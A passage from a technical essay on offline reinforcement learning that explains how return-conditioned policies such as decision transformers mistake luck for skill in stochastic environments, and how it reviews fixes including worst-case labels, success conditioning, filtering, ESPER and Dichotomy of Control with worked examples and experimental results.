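With the highest target return, the decision transformer crashed every time the car in front braked. The highest returns in the data all came from trips on which the car in front didn't brake, so driving fast was safe. With the best driver's average return as the target, the decision transformer never crashed, but it didn't take advantage of a clear road either. Villaflor and colleagues found a better target by trial and error but describe it as quite arbitrary.

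Their own remedy trains two separate models, one for what the agent might do and one for how the world might respond. For each candidate behaviour, the planner finds the response with the lowest return, then chooses the behaviour whose worst case is best. This scored 78.5 on the driving task, about the same as the best driver in the data. It also picks the right action in the example with 10 and −10, because a worst case of 4 is better than a worst case of −10. But the planner considers only the worst case instead of averaging over possible outcomes, so it would turn down a 99% chance of 100 in favour of a certain 1.

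Yang and colleagues also object that the separation is incomplete. The codes for different behaviours come from recorded stretches of driving, which include what happened around the car, so a code for "keep up speed" may also indicate that the road was clear.

The evidence that high targets make a policy too optimistic is weaker in a realistic driving simulator. On a benchmark in which cars cross an unfamiliar town in dense traffic, the decision transformer completed 92% of trips with the highest target and 96% with a tuned one, while behaviour cloning completed 95%. The highest target did worst, as expected, but its results varied by about seven points between training runs. On a harder benchmark with lane changes and motorway driving, the highest target scored 63 against 52 for cloning and had fewer than half as many collisions per kilometre. A tuned target scored 70, the best of all the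 trained methods. When other drivers mostly behave predictably, asking for a high return seems to select for skilful driving more than for luck.

### Inference that changes the odds

The family of methods that Levine reviews, in which one conditions on a "yes" at every step, shows where the optimism comes from in mathematical terms. After conditioning, the probability of a whole episode is proportional to

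p(s₁) · ∏ p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t))

The middle factor describes the environment. If the environment is deterministic, this factor only rules out impossible episodes, and the resulting policy is sound. If it is stochastic, conditioning makes the probability of moving to state s′ proportional to p(s′ | s, a) · exp V(s′). Good states therefore appear more likely than they really are, and the policy is suited to these distorted probabilities.

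Levine's correction, which lets only the policy change, is a case of variational inference. This means looking for the closest match to a distribution among candidates of a restricted form, in this case:

q(episode) = p(s₁) · ∏ p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · π(a_t | s_t)

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log q minus the log of the conditioned distribution. The environment's probabilities appear in both logarithms and cancel. Minimising what remains is the same as maximising

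E[Σ r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)]

The first term is the ordinary average return, and the second is a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

The gambling game shows how much the correction matters. If each point counts as one unit of reward, exact inference puts 95% probability on the large gamble and averages about −4.7, while the variational version puts 97% on the sure payment and averages 0.88. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the bonus for variety relatively smaller. Exact inference still favours the large gamble, now choosing it almost every time, and the variational version almost always chooses the sure payment.

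### Opponents as a source of luck

In a game against an opponent, the return depends on how well the opponent plays. From the agent's point of view, a weak opponent in the training data is a matter of luck. But unlike dice, opponents can learn to play better, so this luck can get worse when the policy is in use.

*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) starts with a small game in which the agent moves and then the opponent replies. Both players move at random in the training data. Either of the agent's moves can lead to the top score of 6 if the reply is bad enough, so a policy conditioned on a score of 6 uses both. A strong opponent can limit the agent to 0 after one move and 1 after the other. Conditioning on average returns does not fix this, because the move that can yield 0 against a strong opponent has the higher average against random replies.

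They also proved that such a policy can succeed if the two players' moves determine everything that happens. In that case, a policy conditioned on a target reaches it when the opponent plays as the opponents in the data did in the games where the agent reached that target. For a policy conditioned on winning, the guarantee therefore covers opponents who play like the ones who lost.

An opponent can do more harm than chance in the gambling game. Suppose the policy is trained on the same data as before, but an opponent decides how each gamble turns out when the policy is used. The policy asked for 1 still takes the small gamble a third of the time and now always gets −6 from it, so its average drops from −0.17 to −1.33. In Tang and colleagues' version of this experiment, a decision transformer asked for 1 could not reliably get 1, and its results got worse as the target rose towards 5.

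To fix this, they replace the label on each recorded move with an estimate of the return that would follow if the opponent made the most damaging reply found in the data, the agent then made its best move, and so on to the end of the game. They estimate this with expectile regression, a form of curve-fitting that penalises errors in one direction much more heavily than errors in the other. This pushes an estimate towards the lowest or highest value in the data instead of the average. A decision transformer then trains on the new labels in the usual way.

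They tested this on Connect Four, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The training data mixed games by nearly random players with games by strong ones. The trained agent moved first and had a target of 1. Its opponents chose optimal moves some of the time and random moves otherwise:

| Opponent's optimal moves | Actual returns as labels | Average returns as labels | Worst-case returns as labels |
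|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1 | −0.98 | −1 |

Any player does worse against stronger opponents, so the differences between columns are more informative than the decline down each column. The three agents learned from the same games with the same kind of network, and changing only the labels raised the score by 0.59 points against the opponent that played optimally 70% of the time. None of the agents did well against a perfect opponent, although the player who moves first in Connect Four can always force a win.

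Worst-case labels have drawbacks too. With the most pessimistic setting, the agent became too cautious to take full advantage of a weak opponent. In simulated walking and running tasks where an adversary interferes with the agent's movements, worst-case labels gave the best result on only five of nine datasets.

Trajectory planners have the same problem with opponents. Villaflor and colleagues cite an earlier chess experiment with MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model of the game. Its performance collapsed when it treated the other player as an unknown part of the environment rather than as someone trying to win.

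In games that involve both an opponent and chance, worst-case labels can bring back the original problem. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) describes a game in which the agent can take a guaranteed 8 or try a risky move. After the opponent's best reply, the risky move leads to a position worth 5 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 15 with probability 0.1. The risky move is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 on average, so the agent should take the 8.

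The worst-case method of 2024 overrates the risky move. When it looks for the best continuation after the opponent's reply, it searches over the chance outcomes in the data as well as the agent's next moves, so it selects the lucky result of 15. The 2025 version first averages over chance, then takes the worst case over the opponent's replies. It had the best worst-case returns on average across five small artificial games, with training data that covered every possible course of play.

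## When imitating successes improves a policy

Learning from outcomes can be safe even when luck plays a part, although the gambling game seems to show otherwise. Engineers routinely improve policies in a very similar way. They collect many attempts, keep the successful ones and train the policy to imitate them. Russo proved in 2026 that this procedure, called success conditioning, never lowers the success rate, however random the environment is. The main condition is that success is a yes-or-no event whose probability the engineer actually wants to raise.

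### Why luck does no harm here

Let V(s) be how often the behaviour policy succeeds from state s, and Q(s, a) how often it succeeds after taking action a there. The earlier formula for conditioning then gives the success-conditioned policy:

π₊(a | s) = π0(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Q(s, a) already averages over luck, so an action that needs luck to succeed gets credit only for the fraction of times it succeeds. This was also true in the gambling game. Conditioning on a return of 5 raised the chance of getting 5 from one in six to one in two, but that chance was a poor proxy for the average return.

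The proof is short. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), and its average over the behaviour policy's own choices is zero. Its average over the new policy's choices is

Σ π0(a | s) · (1 + A(s, a)/V(s)) · A(s, a) = E[A(s, a)²] / V(s)

where E is the average over π0's choices. A square can't be negative, so letting the new policy make one choice in state s never hurts. Letting it make every choice doesn't hurt either, because better choices late in an episode only make the earlier states more valuable.

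Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, had already proved a version of this for policies that pursue a single goal. Brun and Sun extended it to rewards that arrive throughout an episode. Their update has the same form but uses average returns instead of success rates, though the result is no longer the distribution of actions given some event.

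The theorem also assumes that the behaviour policy chose its actions using only the recorded state. The drivers with radios break this assumption. They arrived within 30 minutes on 95% of trips, but an agent without a radio, conditioned on arriving within 30 minutes, would do so on only 76% of trips.

### How far the policy moves

Dividing the average advantage by V(s) gives the relative improvement, which Russo shows is equal to a quantity called action-influence:

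I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / mean of Q(s, a))²

Both the mean and the standard deviation are taken over the behaviour policy's choices, so this is the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates. It is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, or if all its actions succeed equally often.

It also equals the distance between the old and new policies, if one measures distance by the chi-squared divergence:

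χ²(π₊ ‖ π0) = Σ (π₊(a | s) − π0(a | s))² / π0(a | s)

We can check this with the two roads. Suppose success means a 20-minute trip, which happens on 30% of shortcut trips and 10% of main-road trips.

- **Action-influence.** The mean success rate is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the influence is (0.1/0.2)² = 0.25.
- **Policy change.** The shortcut's share rises from 50% to 75%, and the main road's falls from 50% to 25%. The divergence is 0.25²/0.5 + 0.25²/0.5 = 0.25.
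- **Relative improvement.** The success rate rises from 20% to 25%, an increase of a quarter.

In episodes with several steps, the success rate from a state rises by at least the fraction I(s), and may rise by more because the later choices also improve.

Russo uses this identity to place success conditioning among trust-region methods, which choose the policy with the greatest estimated improvement within a fixed distance of the old one, since estimates based on old behaviour become less reliable further away. Success conditioning exactly solves a problem of this kind. The distance is chi-squared divergence, averaged over the states that occur in successful episodes, and the limit is the action-influence averaged in the same way. The data therefore determine the limit, whereas the engineer picks it in the best-known trust-region methods.

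The limit can be very tight. In Russo's example, one action succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. The behaviour policy takes each half the time, so it succeeds half the time. Among the successes, 49.5% used the first action and 50.5% used the second, so these are the new policy's probabilities. Its success rate is

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which matches the relative improvement. Always taking the second action would succeed with probability 0.505, and conditioning closes only 1% of the gap between the original policy and that one. Russo regards this as the typical failure of exact success conditioning, where the policy hardly changes rather than getting worse.

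The limit can also be loose. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example of the neglected good action, the behaviour policy succeeds about 2% of the time, and conditioning raises that to 50%. The action-influence there is about 24. The difference arises because π₊ multiplies an action's probability by Q/V, which is at most 1/V. If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, an action's probability can at most double, but if it succeeds 2% of the time, a good action's probability can grow fiftyfold.

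Imitating successes is also related to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its success rate fastest. Russo shows that the first small training step towards imitating the successes goes in exactly that direction, with its size divided by the current success rate. Later steps on the same data differ because they keep moving towards π₊ instead of re-estimating the direction for the updated policy.

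### Turning a return into a success

Most tasks produce returns rather than successes. To apply the theorem to them, Russo rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A policy's success rate then equals its average rescaled return, so raising the success rate also raises the average return. Russo calls this a faithful reduction. Eysenbach and colleagues had used random labels in the same way and showed that training on them amounts to reward-weighted regression, an older method that copies each action with a weight proportional to the return that followed.

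In the gambling game, returns run from −15 to 5, so the rescaled return is (return + 15)/20. A return of −15 becomes 0, −6 becomes 0.45, 1 becomes 0.8 and 5 becomes 1. The success rates of the three options are therefore:

- **Large gamble:** (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5
- **Small gamble:** (0.8 + 0.45)/2 = 0.625
- **Sure payment:** 0.8

The options are equally common in the data, so the new shares are proportional to these rates: 26%, 32% and 42%. The average return is

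0.260 × (−5) + 0.325 × (−2.5) + 0.416 × 1 ≈ −1.69

This is better than the original −2.17, as the theorem guarantees. The same labels also help in the two-road example. If a 60-minute trip counts as 0 and a 20-minute trip as 1, the average trip time drops from 38.5 minutes to 34.3, whereas conditioning on 20 minutes raised it to 43.25.

But raising the average return to −1.69 is a modest gain when the sure payment is available every time. The three success rates are fairly close together, so conditioning shifts the actions' shares only a little. For a single choice, the gain in average return is the variance of the actions' average returns divided by the distance from the lowest point on the scale to the overall average. Here that is 6.06/12.83 = 0.47. If the scale had to reach down to −115, to allow for some disaster elsewhere in the task, the gain would shrink to about 0.05. The labels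 would still be faithful, but almost every episode would count as a success.

### What a stricter criterion gains and risks

In practice, people usually define success by a threshold, such as a return of at least 1. Russo treats this as a substitute for the faithful labels and gives an exact formula for its effect at each state:

gain with the substitute / gain with faithful labels = √(Ĩ / I) × alignment

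Gain is the average true advantage of the new policy's choice. I is the action-influence under faithful labels, and Ĩ is the same quantity under the substitute. Alignment is the correlation between the actions' true advantages and their advantages under the substitute, taken across the behaviour policy's choices. A stricter criterion helps if it separates the actions more sharply without ranking them too differently.

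The gambling game shows both effects:

| What counts as success | Action-influence | Alignment | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 0.037 | 1 | −1.69 |
| −6 or more | 0.080 | 0.81 | −1.60 |
| 1 or more | 0.125 | 0.91 | −1.375 |
| Exactly 1 | 0.667 | 0.995 | −0.17 |
| Exactly 5 | 2.000 | −0.81 | −5 |

For "exactly 1", the first factor is √(0.667/0.037) ≈ 4.26 and the second is 0.995. Multiplying them by the faithful gain of 0.47 gives 2.00, which raises the average from −2.17 to −0.17. For "exactly 5", the first factor is larger, about 7.4, but the alignment is negative, so the policy moves far in the wrong direction.

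Raising the success threshold from −6 to 1 improves the policy, but raising it to 5 makes it much worse. Defining success as a return of exactly 1 works best, but only because it counts a return of 5 as a failure, which would be an odd choice for anyone who didn't already know how the game works.

The table also shows a limit of a diagnostic that Russo proposes. Since policy change equals relative improvement, an engineer could estimate the improvement without running the new policy, by comparing the two policies' action probabilities on held-out successful episodes. In a plain-language summary, Russo says that the theory shows how to tell success from failure before deployment. This holds for the criterion used in training, but a large change is a good sign only if that criterion is aligned with the objective. In the table, the policy change equals the action-influence, so it is largest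 for the worst policy.

Russo's example of this trade-off has 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly close to 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and is fairly dependable. The behaviour policy takes all 100 equally often. Moderately high thresholds improve the average reward by substantially more than faithful labels do, because the dependable action exceeds them more often. Thresholds above a certain point favour the erratic actions, which get very close to 1 more often, and the average reward falls below the behaviour policy's.

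If all the erratic actions have the same typical spread (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5), faithful labels raise the special action's share from 1% to 1.8%. A threshold of 0.8 raises it to about 3%, which is close to the maximum for any threshold, and a threshold of 0.99 cuts it to about 0.2%. Choosing the threshold well more than doubles the gain from faithful labels, but the average reward still rises only from 0.504 to about 0.512, while always taking the special action would earn 0.9.

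### Keeping the top few percent

A common alternative is to imitate a fixed percentage of episodes, starting from the best. This is also a threshold, but the data determine its level. In the gambling game, two-thirds of episodes return 1 or more, so imitating the top two-thirds gives an average return of −1.375. Imitating the top half, with ties broken at random, gives −1.78. Imitating the top tenth gives −5, because all of those episodes are large gambles that won.

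De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) designed a softer version for training language-model agents and analyse it in *Follow the Winners*. Their method draws small random batches from a store of past episodes and keeps the best few in each batch. Only the ranking matters, so one enormous return cannot dominate the training. They show that the rule favours risk by a bounded amount that depends on how strict the selection is.

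In the gambling game, keeping the better of two random episodes gives an average return of −1.97, slightly better than the original −2.17. Keeping the best of three gives −2.30, which is worse than the original, and keeping the best of ten gives −4.22. De Vries and colleagues regard some attraction to risk as an acceptable drawback of using rankings to reduce noise. In this game, the drawback outweighs the benefit when selection is even slightly stronger than the better of two.

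Filtering works much better on standard tests. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) compared filtering with decision transformers on nine walking and running datasets, altered so that the whole reward arrives at the end of the episode, and on two robot-arm tasks in which an episode either succeeds or fails. For filtering, they trained a plain network to imitate the top 10% of episodes in the walking and running datasets and all the successful episodes in the robot-arm tasks.

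| Method | Walking and running (average score) | Robot arm (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating everything | 38.7 | 45% |
| Imitating the best episodes | 78.2 | 89% |
| Decision transformer | 75.4 | 86% |
| Decision transformer, best episodes only | 72.9 | 91% |

Filtering roughly doubled the scores of plain imitation. It also beat the decision transformer on seven of the nine walking and running datasets, though most of those differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. The comparison is best read as a draw, which still favours filtered imitation, the simpler method, because its network has about half as many parameters and trains in about a third of the time. Omori and colleagues suggest that when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the return label does little more than mark which episodes were good.

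These results say little about luck, since the walking and running tasks are almost deterministic.

A strict filter also throws away most of the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved similar error bounds for filtering and for return conditioning, but the bound for filtering depends on the number of episodes kept, not the number collected. A return-conditioned model can also use the poor episodes, but it may need to be larger because it has to learn how behaviour varies with the return.

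### Better than which policy?

The theorem compares the new policy with the behaviour policy, which can be easy to improve on when one agent has been pursuing several goals. Suppose a robot starts at a fork. The left path leads to the kitchen with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the garage, and the right path does the reverse. The robot already goes left when told to reach the kitchen and right when told to reach the garage, so it reaches its goal 80% of the time.

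Now an engineer records equal numbers of both kinds of trip, labels each with the room the robot actually reached, and trains a new policy on all of them. Of the trips that ended in the kitchen, 80% took the left path and 20% took the right. When told to go to the kitchen, the new policy chooses paths in the same proportions and succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is higher than the 50% of recorded trips that ended in the kitchen, but lower than the robot's earlier success rate.

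Eysenbach and colleagues describe imitating successes as an averaging step followed by an improvement step. Averaging merges the policies for the different goals into one, and conditioning then improves on the merged policy. Only the second step is guaranteed to improve the policy. In their example, the two steps together reduce the reward by about 13%.

They fix this by training a second network to predict the action without the goal as input. The ratio of the two networks' predictions shows how much each action helps with the goal, and the new policy applies this ratio to the old policy for that goal, rather than to the merged policy. In the fork example, this keeps the robot on the left path whenever it is told to go to the kitchen.

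On standard goal-reaching tasks, the median gain from this change was only 3%. It was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the simpler method looked good on the standard tasks by accident, because the data for those tasks were close to uniform.

### Successful episodes visit luckier states

The theorem describes the exact success-conditioned policy. A real network approximates it, and the engineer can check the approximation only on states from the successful episodes. In a random environment, the new policy will reach different states.

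Suppose every driver must use the railway crossing, and the gates are open on 30% of trips. Drivers arrive on time on 90% of trips with open gates and 10% of trips with closed gates, so 34% of all trips succeed. The gates were open on 0.27/0.34 = 79% of the successful trips. A policy trained on those trips therefore learns mostly from open gates, but the gates will be closed on 70% of the trips where it is used. In general, success conditioning multiplies the frequency of each state s by its probability of success, V(s), divided by the overall success rate. It therefore under-represents the states from which success is unlikely, which are often the states where a good decision matters most.

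Russo's bound on the resulting error is

|success rate of the network − success rate of π₊| ≤ √(MΔ/2)

Δ is how much worse the network predicts the actions in successful episodes than π₊ would, summed over an episode. M is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often π₊ visits a state to how often successful episodes visited it. At the crossing, M is 0.70/0.21 ≈ 3.4. If Δ is 0.01, the bound is about 13 percentage points, compared with 7 if M were 1.

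Russo states that M is 1 whenever the environment is deterministic. The reasoning is that when the state and action determine what happens next, conditioning on success can change only the actions, and π₊ copies these exactly. This also requires every episode to start in the same state, or in states with equal chances of success. If some starting states are easier than others, successful episodes come disproportionately from the easier ones, even in a deterministic environment.

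### Too little data and too few examples

With limited data, the guarantee that the policy will not get worse no longer holds. In Russo's example with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, 100 attempts produce about 50 successes. The better action's share of those is typically between 43% and 58%, so the new policy has nearly an even chance of favouring the worse action. It takes about 40,000 successes for the better action's expected share to be two standard errors above half.

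The diagnostic has the same weakness. With 50 successes, chance alone moves the policy by a chi-squared divergence of about 0.02 on average, 200 times the true improvement. Russo leaves open how well policy change tracks improvement in realistic training.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound for return-conditioned policies trained on limited data. The bound grows as the states the policy visits differ more from those in the data, and as the target return becomes rarer. The part due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In one of their deterministic examples, any target return that would make the policy prefer the better first action occurs in fewer than one in 10^(H/2) episodes, where H is the number of steps, which is fewer than one in ten billion for a 20-step task.

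Actions that are rare in the data are a problem even when the success rates are known exactly, because chi-squared divergence penalises any policy that gives them much probability. If the behaviour policy chooses an action once in 10,000 times and the chi-squared divergence is limited to 1, the new policy can choose that action at most about 1% of the time. With the same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old, it could choose the action up to about 15% of the time.

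Some caution is reasonable, since 10,000 choices would contain only about one example of this action. If that attempt succeeded and the overall success rate was one half, filtering would double the action's probability. If it failed, filtering would remove the action, however good it was.

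## Conditioning on variables that luck cannot move

Success conditioning is safe in random environments, but its steps are often small. Two papers from 2022 keep the ambitious target and change the conditioning variable so it carries no information about luck. For example, asking for the kind of trip that averages 29 minutes, rather than for a 20-minute trip, avoids selecting the days when the railway gates were open.

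### A test for targets

Paster and colleagues call a target consistently achievable if a policy conditioned on it always reaches it, and they offer a test for such targets. Let h_t stand for everything up to and including the state at step t. A target z passes if, at every step,

P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, z) = P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

where both probabilities describe the training data. Someone who already knows the history and the latest action learns nothing more about the next state by hearing that the episode reached z.

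To see why passing is enough, compare how often an episode occurs under the conditioned policy with how often it occurs among the recorded episodes that reached z:

- **Policy given z:** ∏ P(a_t | h_t, z) · P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)
- **Data, given z:** ∏ P(a_t | h_t, z) · P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, z)

The first factors match because the policy copies them from the data, and the second factors match if z passes the test. When both match, the policy produces the same mix of episodes as the part of the data that reached z, so every episode it produces also reaches z.

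The proof assumes a policy that remembers the whole history. An earlier version of the theorem allowed memoryless policies, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. In it, an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and the state doesn't record the first one. The target is to make the same choice twice. Half of the episodes that hit the target are 0, 0 and half are 1, 1, so a memoryless policy chooses at random both times and misses half the time, even though the environment involves no luck. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem and report that memoryless policies still work well in practice.

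They also state the converse, that a target is achievable only if it passes the test. They argue that if a policy always reaches z, conditioning the policy's own episodes on z changes nothing. They then infer that conditioning the data on z doesn't change the next-state probabilities either. This doesn't follow, because the data also contain episodes that missed z.

A driving example shows that the converse is false. One car follows another, and the car in front brakes hard on half of all trips. Half of the drivers behind always brake in response, and the other half never do and crash. On the remaining trips the road is clear and nobody brakes. If the target is "no braking" by the driver behind, three-quarters of trips meet it, and the road was clear on two-thirds of those, compared with half of all trips. Meeting the target is therefore evidence of luck, so the target fails the test. Yet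 a policy conditioned on it always reaches it, by never braking. Luck may make an achievable target more or less likely, as long as it never rules the target out.

A third of the recorded trips without braking ended in a crash, but a policy that never brakes crashes half the time. A target that passes the test avoids this mismatch. The policy then produces the same mix of episodes as the data for that target, so the average return in the data correctly predicts the policy's. The two methods from 2022 depend on this.

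| Conditioning variable | Does it pass the test? |
|---|---|
| Return | Not if luck affects it. A 20-minute trip by the shortcut reveals that the gates were open. |
| Final state | Not if luck affects it. Reaching the far side of an icy lake is evidence of not having slipped. |
| Sequence of actions | Not if the behaviour policy reacted to chance events. "No braking" suggests a clear road. |
| The driver's rule, such as "brake if the car in front does" | Yes, if luck is the same for drivers with different rules. |
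| Average return of the drivers who follow a given rule | Yes, under the same condition. |

### ESPER: labelling episodes with the average of their kind

A driving log doesn't say which rule each driver followed, so a method has to work out the groups from the episodes themselves. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER (short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations), does so in three phases:

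1. **Cluster the episodes.** A network reads each episode and assigns it to a cluster. A second network predicts each action from the state and the cluster, and a third predicts the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training pushes the clustering network to help the action predictor and hinder the state predictor.
2. **Average the returns.** Another network predicts the return from the cluster. Training it with squared error makes its output the cluster's average return. In practice it also takes the first state and action as input, which improved the results.
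3. **Train the policy.** An ordinary return-conditioned policy learns from the same episodes, with these averages as labels in place of the actual returns.

The clustering network minimises

−β_act · log P(a_t | s_t, cluster) + β_adv · log P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, cluster)

The state predictor is trained to raise the second probability and the clustering network to lower it, in alternating updates, a method called adversarial training. Without the first term, putting every episode into one cluster would be a perfect solution. The weights β_act and β_adv set the balance between the two terms.

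With the coin-tossing drivers, a cluster of 20-minute trips would help the state predictor, because every shortcut trip in it had open gates. Clusters that separate the two roads help the action predictor but add nothing to what the state predictor can already infer from the action. The shortcut cluster averages 48 minutes and the main-road cluster averages 29. A policy conditioned on an average of 29 takes the main road every time and achieves that average.

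If the environment is deterministic, the history and action determine the next state, so only the action term matters. With enough clusters, each episode then gets its own cluster, and its label is just its own return. On the nine standard walking and running datasets, which are nearly deterministic, ESPER averaged about 64 and the decision transformer about 63.

On three tasks that do involve luck, the highest average returns were as follows, where 1 is the best possible:

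| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a near-perfect player and half from a player that only used that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. The second player's wins are quick and depend on luck, so a policy conditioned on winning copies some of its moves.

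The size of ESPER's advantage in Connect Four is uncertain. Paster and colleagues write that the return-conditioned agent could not average more than 0.2, but it scored 0.80 in their main results. The lower figure fits the 0.24 that agent scored in a separate test, which used a simple network instead of a transformer. ESPER scored 0.99 with both networks. In the gambling game and 2048, the choice of network made little difference to either method's results.

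ESPER's returns also followed its targets more closely. In 2048, it could win from 30% to 80% of its games, depending on the target, and more data brought its results closer to the target. This makes the operator's job easier, because the highest label in the data is a result the policy can be expected to match, rather than the luckiest result recorded.

Paster and colleagues checked their explanation by training several versions of ESPER, with different settings, on the gambling game. The versions whose clusters helped the state predictor most earned the lowest returns.

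### Dichotomy of Control: a summary without luck

Yang and colleagues' method, Dichotomy of Control, takes its name from the Stoic distinction between what people can control and what they can't. An encoder network compresses the future part of an episode into a list of numbers, z, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and z. The encoder may put anything into z that helps predict the actions, subject to two constraints at every step:

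I(r_t ; z | h_t, a_t) = 0 and I(s_{t+1} ; z | h_t, a_t) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent. The second constraint is Paster and colleagues' test, and the first extends it to rewards. If z recorded whether each trip by the shortcut took 20 minutes, it would carry 0.88 bits about the gates, which would violate the constraint. But z may record which road the driver took, since the action already reveals that.

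A network cannot set mutual information to zero directly, so the method trains a scoring network f to detect violations. The scorer sees z, the history, the action, and a reward and next state. Its task is to give a high score to the reward and next state that really followed and low scores to ones drawn at random from the dataset (r̃ and s̃). It maximises

E[ f(r_t, s_{t+1}, z, h_t, a_t) − log E[exp f(r̃, s̃, z, h_t, a_t)] ]

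while the encoder minimises the same quantity. This kind of training is called contrastive because it compares real examples with random ones. The history and action let the scorer do fairly well whatever z contains, and the encoder can't change that. It can only take away the extra help that z gives. As in ESPER, two networks work against each other.

Two further networks are trained. One learns which summaries are plausible from a given starting state, p(z | s_1), and the other learns the average return for each summary, V(z). When the policy is run, the program draws many summaries from the first network, picks the one with the highest V(z) and keeps it for the whole episode, so the operator doesn't have to supply a target return. Choosing the maximum is safe if z contains no information about luck, because V(z) then averages over luck. In Yang and colleagues' lottery, the program compares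 an average return of 1 with a certain return of 10 and takes the 10.

Their main theorem says that V(z) equals the average return that the policy actually earns when given z, for every z that occurs in the data. It requires three things:

- **The constraints hold exactly.**
- **The data match the environment.** After any recorded history and action, rewards and next states have the same probabilities in the data as they will have for the agent.
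- **The networks are perfect.** The policy and V reproduce the true frequencies and averages in the data.

The proof uses the same comparison of products as before, with a factor for each reward. A second theorem covers memoryless policies if rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action. It is consistent with the counterexample about making the same choice twice because it guarantees only the average return, not the exact sequence of choices.

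The theorem guarantees an accurate forecast but not a good policy. An empty summary satisfies both constraints, and its policy copies the data. Any improvement depends on how much the encoder learns about the different ways people behaved.

### What an ordinary penalty does

Before 2022, researchers had built policies that condition on a learned summary of the future, usually with a variational autoencoder. This type of model also trains an encoder, but it penalises all the information in z, with a weight β that the engineer chooses. Yang and colleagues object that the penalty does not distinguish choice from luck. They call the choice of β "lose-lose", because a β of 1 or more stops the policy from learning varied behaviour and a smaller β lets luck into z.

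This overstates the problem. The total information in z is the sum of what it reveals about the agent's choices and what it reveals about luck. Only the first part helps to predict the actions. With ideal training, the model therefore minimises

β × (bits about luck) − (1 − β) × (bits about choices)

plus a constant. For any β between 0 and 1, the best summary reveals as much as possible about choices and nothing about luck.

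In the driving example, a summary that records whether each driver braked takes 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 concern the driver's choice and 0.31 concern the road. A summary could instead record the driver's type on trips where the car in front brakes, and a coin toss on clear trips, where the type makes no difference. This predicts the actions just as well and takes only 0.5 bits, so the ordinary penalty favours it.

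In practice, though, the preference may be too weak. With β at 0.1, the penalty for those 0.31 bits about the road is only 0.03, which imperfect training could easily miss. Raising β strengthens the preference but also reduces the incentive to learn about choices. Dichotomy of Control avoids this trade-off by penalising only the information about luck.

### Experiments with noise

Yang and colleagues compared their method with a decision transformer and a variational autoencoder on three kinds of task.

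One experiment used Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example of the neglected good action, with the 1% replaced by a variable probability p. With 1,000 recorded choices and p between 0.1 and 0.5, return conditioning still chose the two actions about equally often. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average reward at every p. The variational autoencoder did too when p was small, but near p = 0.5 its results depended heavily on β.

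In the frozen lake task, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes in it. It moves in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slides to one side. The data were 100 episodes from a reasonably good policy, with some of its actions replaced by random ones. With 30% of actions replaced, all three methods did about equally well. With 50% replaced, Dichotomy of Control did best at every level of slipperiness. With 70% replaced, it still found reasonable policies, while the other two did little better than copying the data.

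In four simulated tasks, including ones with a running robot and a humanoid, the researchers added random noise to each action before the simulator carried it out. In mazes with a four-legged robot, they added noise to the rewards instead. Dichotomy of Control and the variational autoencoder both generally beat the decision transformer. Dichotomy of Control's advantage was clearest on the harder tasks, such as the humanoid, while the variational autoencoder failed on a reaching task when β was 1.

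The lake result fits the theory well, because poor data give bad actions more chances to succeed by luck. The comparison with the variational autoencoder is less convincing. Yang and colleagues tried β at 0.1, 1 and 10 and used the best result for each task, but only 0.1 lies in the range where ideal training would reward learning about choices. A few values between 0.1 and 1 would have made a fairer test. They also left ESPER out of these experiments.

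### What the two methods leave unsolved

Yang and colleagues criticise ESPER for conditioning on average return, which can merge different behaviours. Suppose some drivers avoid an obstacle by steering left and others by steering right, with the same average return, so both groups get the same label. Mixing the two behaviours does no harm in theory, because the mixture has the same average return. But a network trained with squared error outputs the average of the two steering angles and drives straight into the obstacle. A sure payment of 10 and a gamble that averages 10 also get the same label. Dichotomy of Control can give two such behaviours different summaries.

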